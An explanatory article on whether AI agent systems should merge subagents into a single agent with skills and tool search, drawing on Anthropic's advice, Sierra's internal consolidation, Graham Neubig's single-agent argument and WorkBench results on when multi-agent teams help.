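In its October 2026 advice to merge subagents, Anthropic describes a common design with more structure than it needs. A classifier sorts requests, a fixed series of steps handles the reasoning, separate branches serve different groups of users, and an orchestrator coordinates them. Current models can do much of that work without the structure. Anthropic suggests one clear system prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses.

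The merged agent relies on skills, and it searches for tools as it needs them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), KIberblick's German summary of the advice, reports that one customer found this approach roughly twice as fast as its multi-agent design. Anthropic doesn't name its customers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

KIberblick also lists common problems in large companies. Departments build overlapping subagents with no clear owner. Each department tests its own part, but nobody measures the overall result. Departments also keep adding rules to a shared system prompt until the rules contradict each other, which produces a "Frankenprompt". Merging agents could make these contradictions worse, unless rules for specific tasks move into skills that the agent loads only when needed. For example, it would load the rules for returns only when a customer wants to return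 something.

Sierra, which builds agents for businesses, merged its own internal agents for a similar reason. According to 虎嗅网's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the company had separate agents for customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. Employees had to work out which one to ask, and tasks that involved several departments lost context. Sierra replaced these agents with a single one that employees reach through one Slack account.

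Neubig argued for single agents in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* when GPT-4o was a leading model, drawing on his experience with the coding platform OpenHands. He described a coding team with separate agents for planning, reproducing a bug, locating it, editing the code and verifying the repair. The verifier in such a team lacks the tools to search for the faulty code again if it needs to. Neubig proposed one agent with all the instructions in one prompt and general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. He acknowledged that a long prompt costs more and can distract the model, a problem that skills now reduce.

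These authors all see some uses for teams. Neubig would keep separate agents when one has access to privileged information or when they act for different people. In a price negotiation, for example, the buyer's agent shouldn't be able to read the seller's lowest acceptable price. Anthropic would keep subagents when, for example, work can run in parallel or the context has grown too large. Such conditions are often met in financial analysis as well as broad web research. An earlier Anthropic guide reports that some teams split by stage of work, with separate agents for planning, execution and review, lost context at every handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the task.

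The evidence is mixed on whether subagents help when a single agent struggles to choose among its tools, which is another of Anthropic's conditions. On WorkBench, which has 16 tools, decentralized teams gained 5.6% and centralized teams lost 1.2%. Kim and colleagues' formula suggests that a team's inefficiency does more harm as the number of tools grows. A developer could therefore try tool search in a single agent first, and add subagents only if it still picks the wrong tools.
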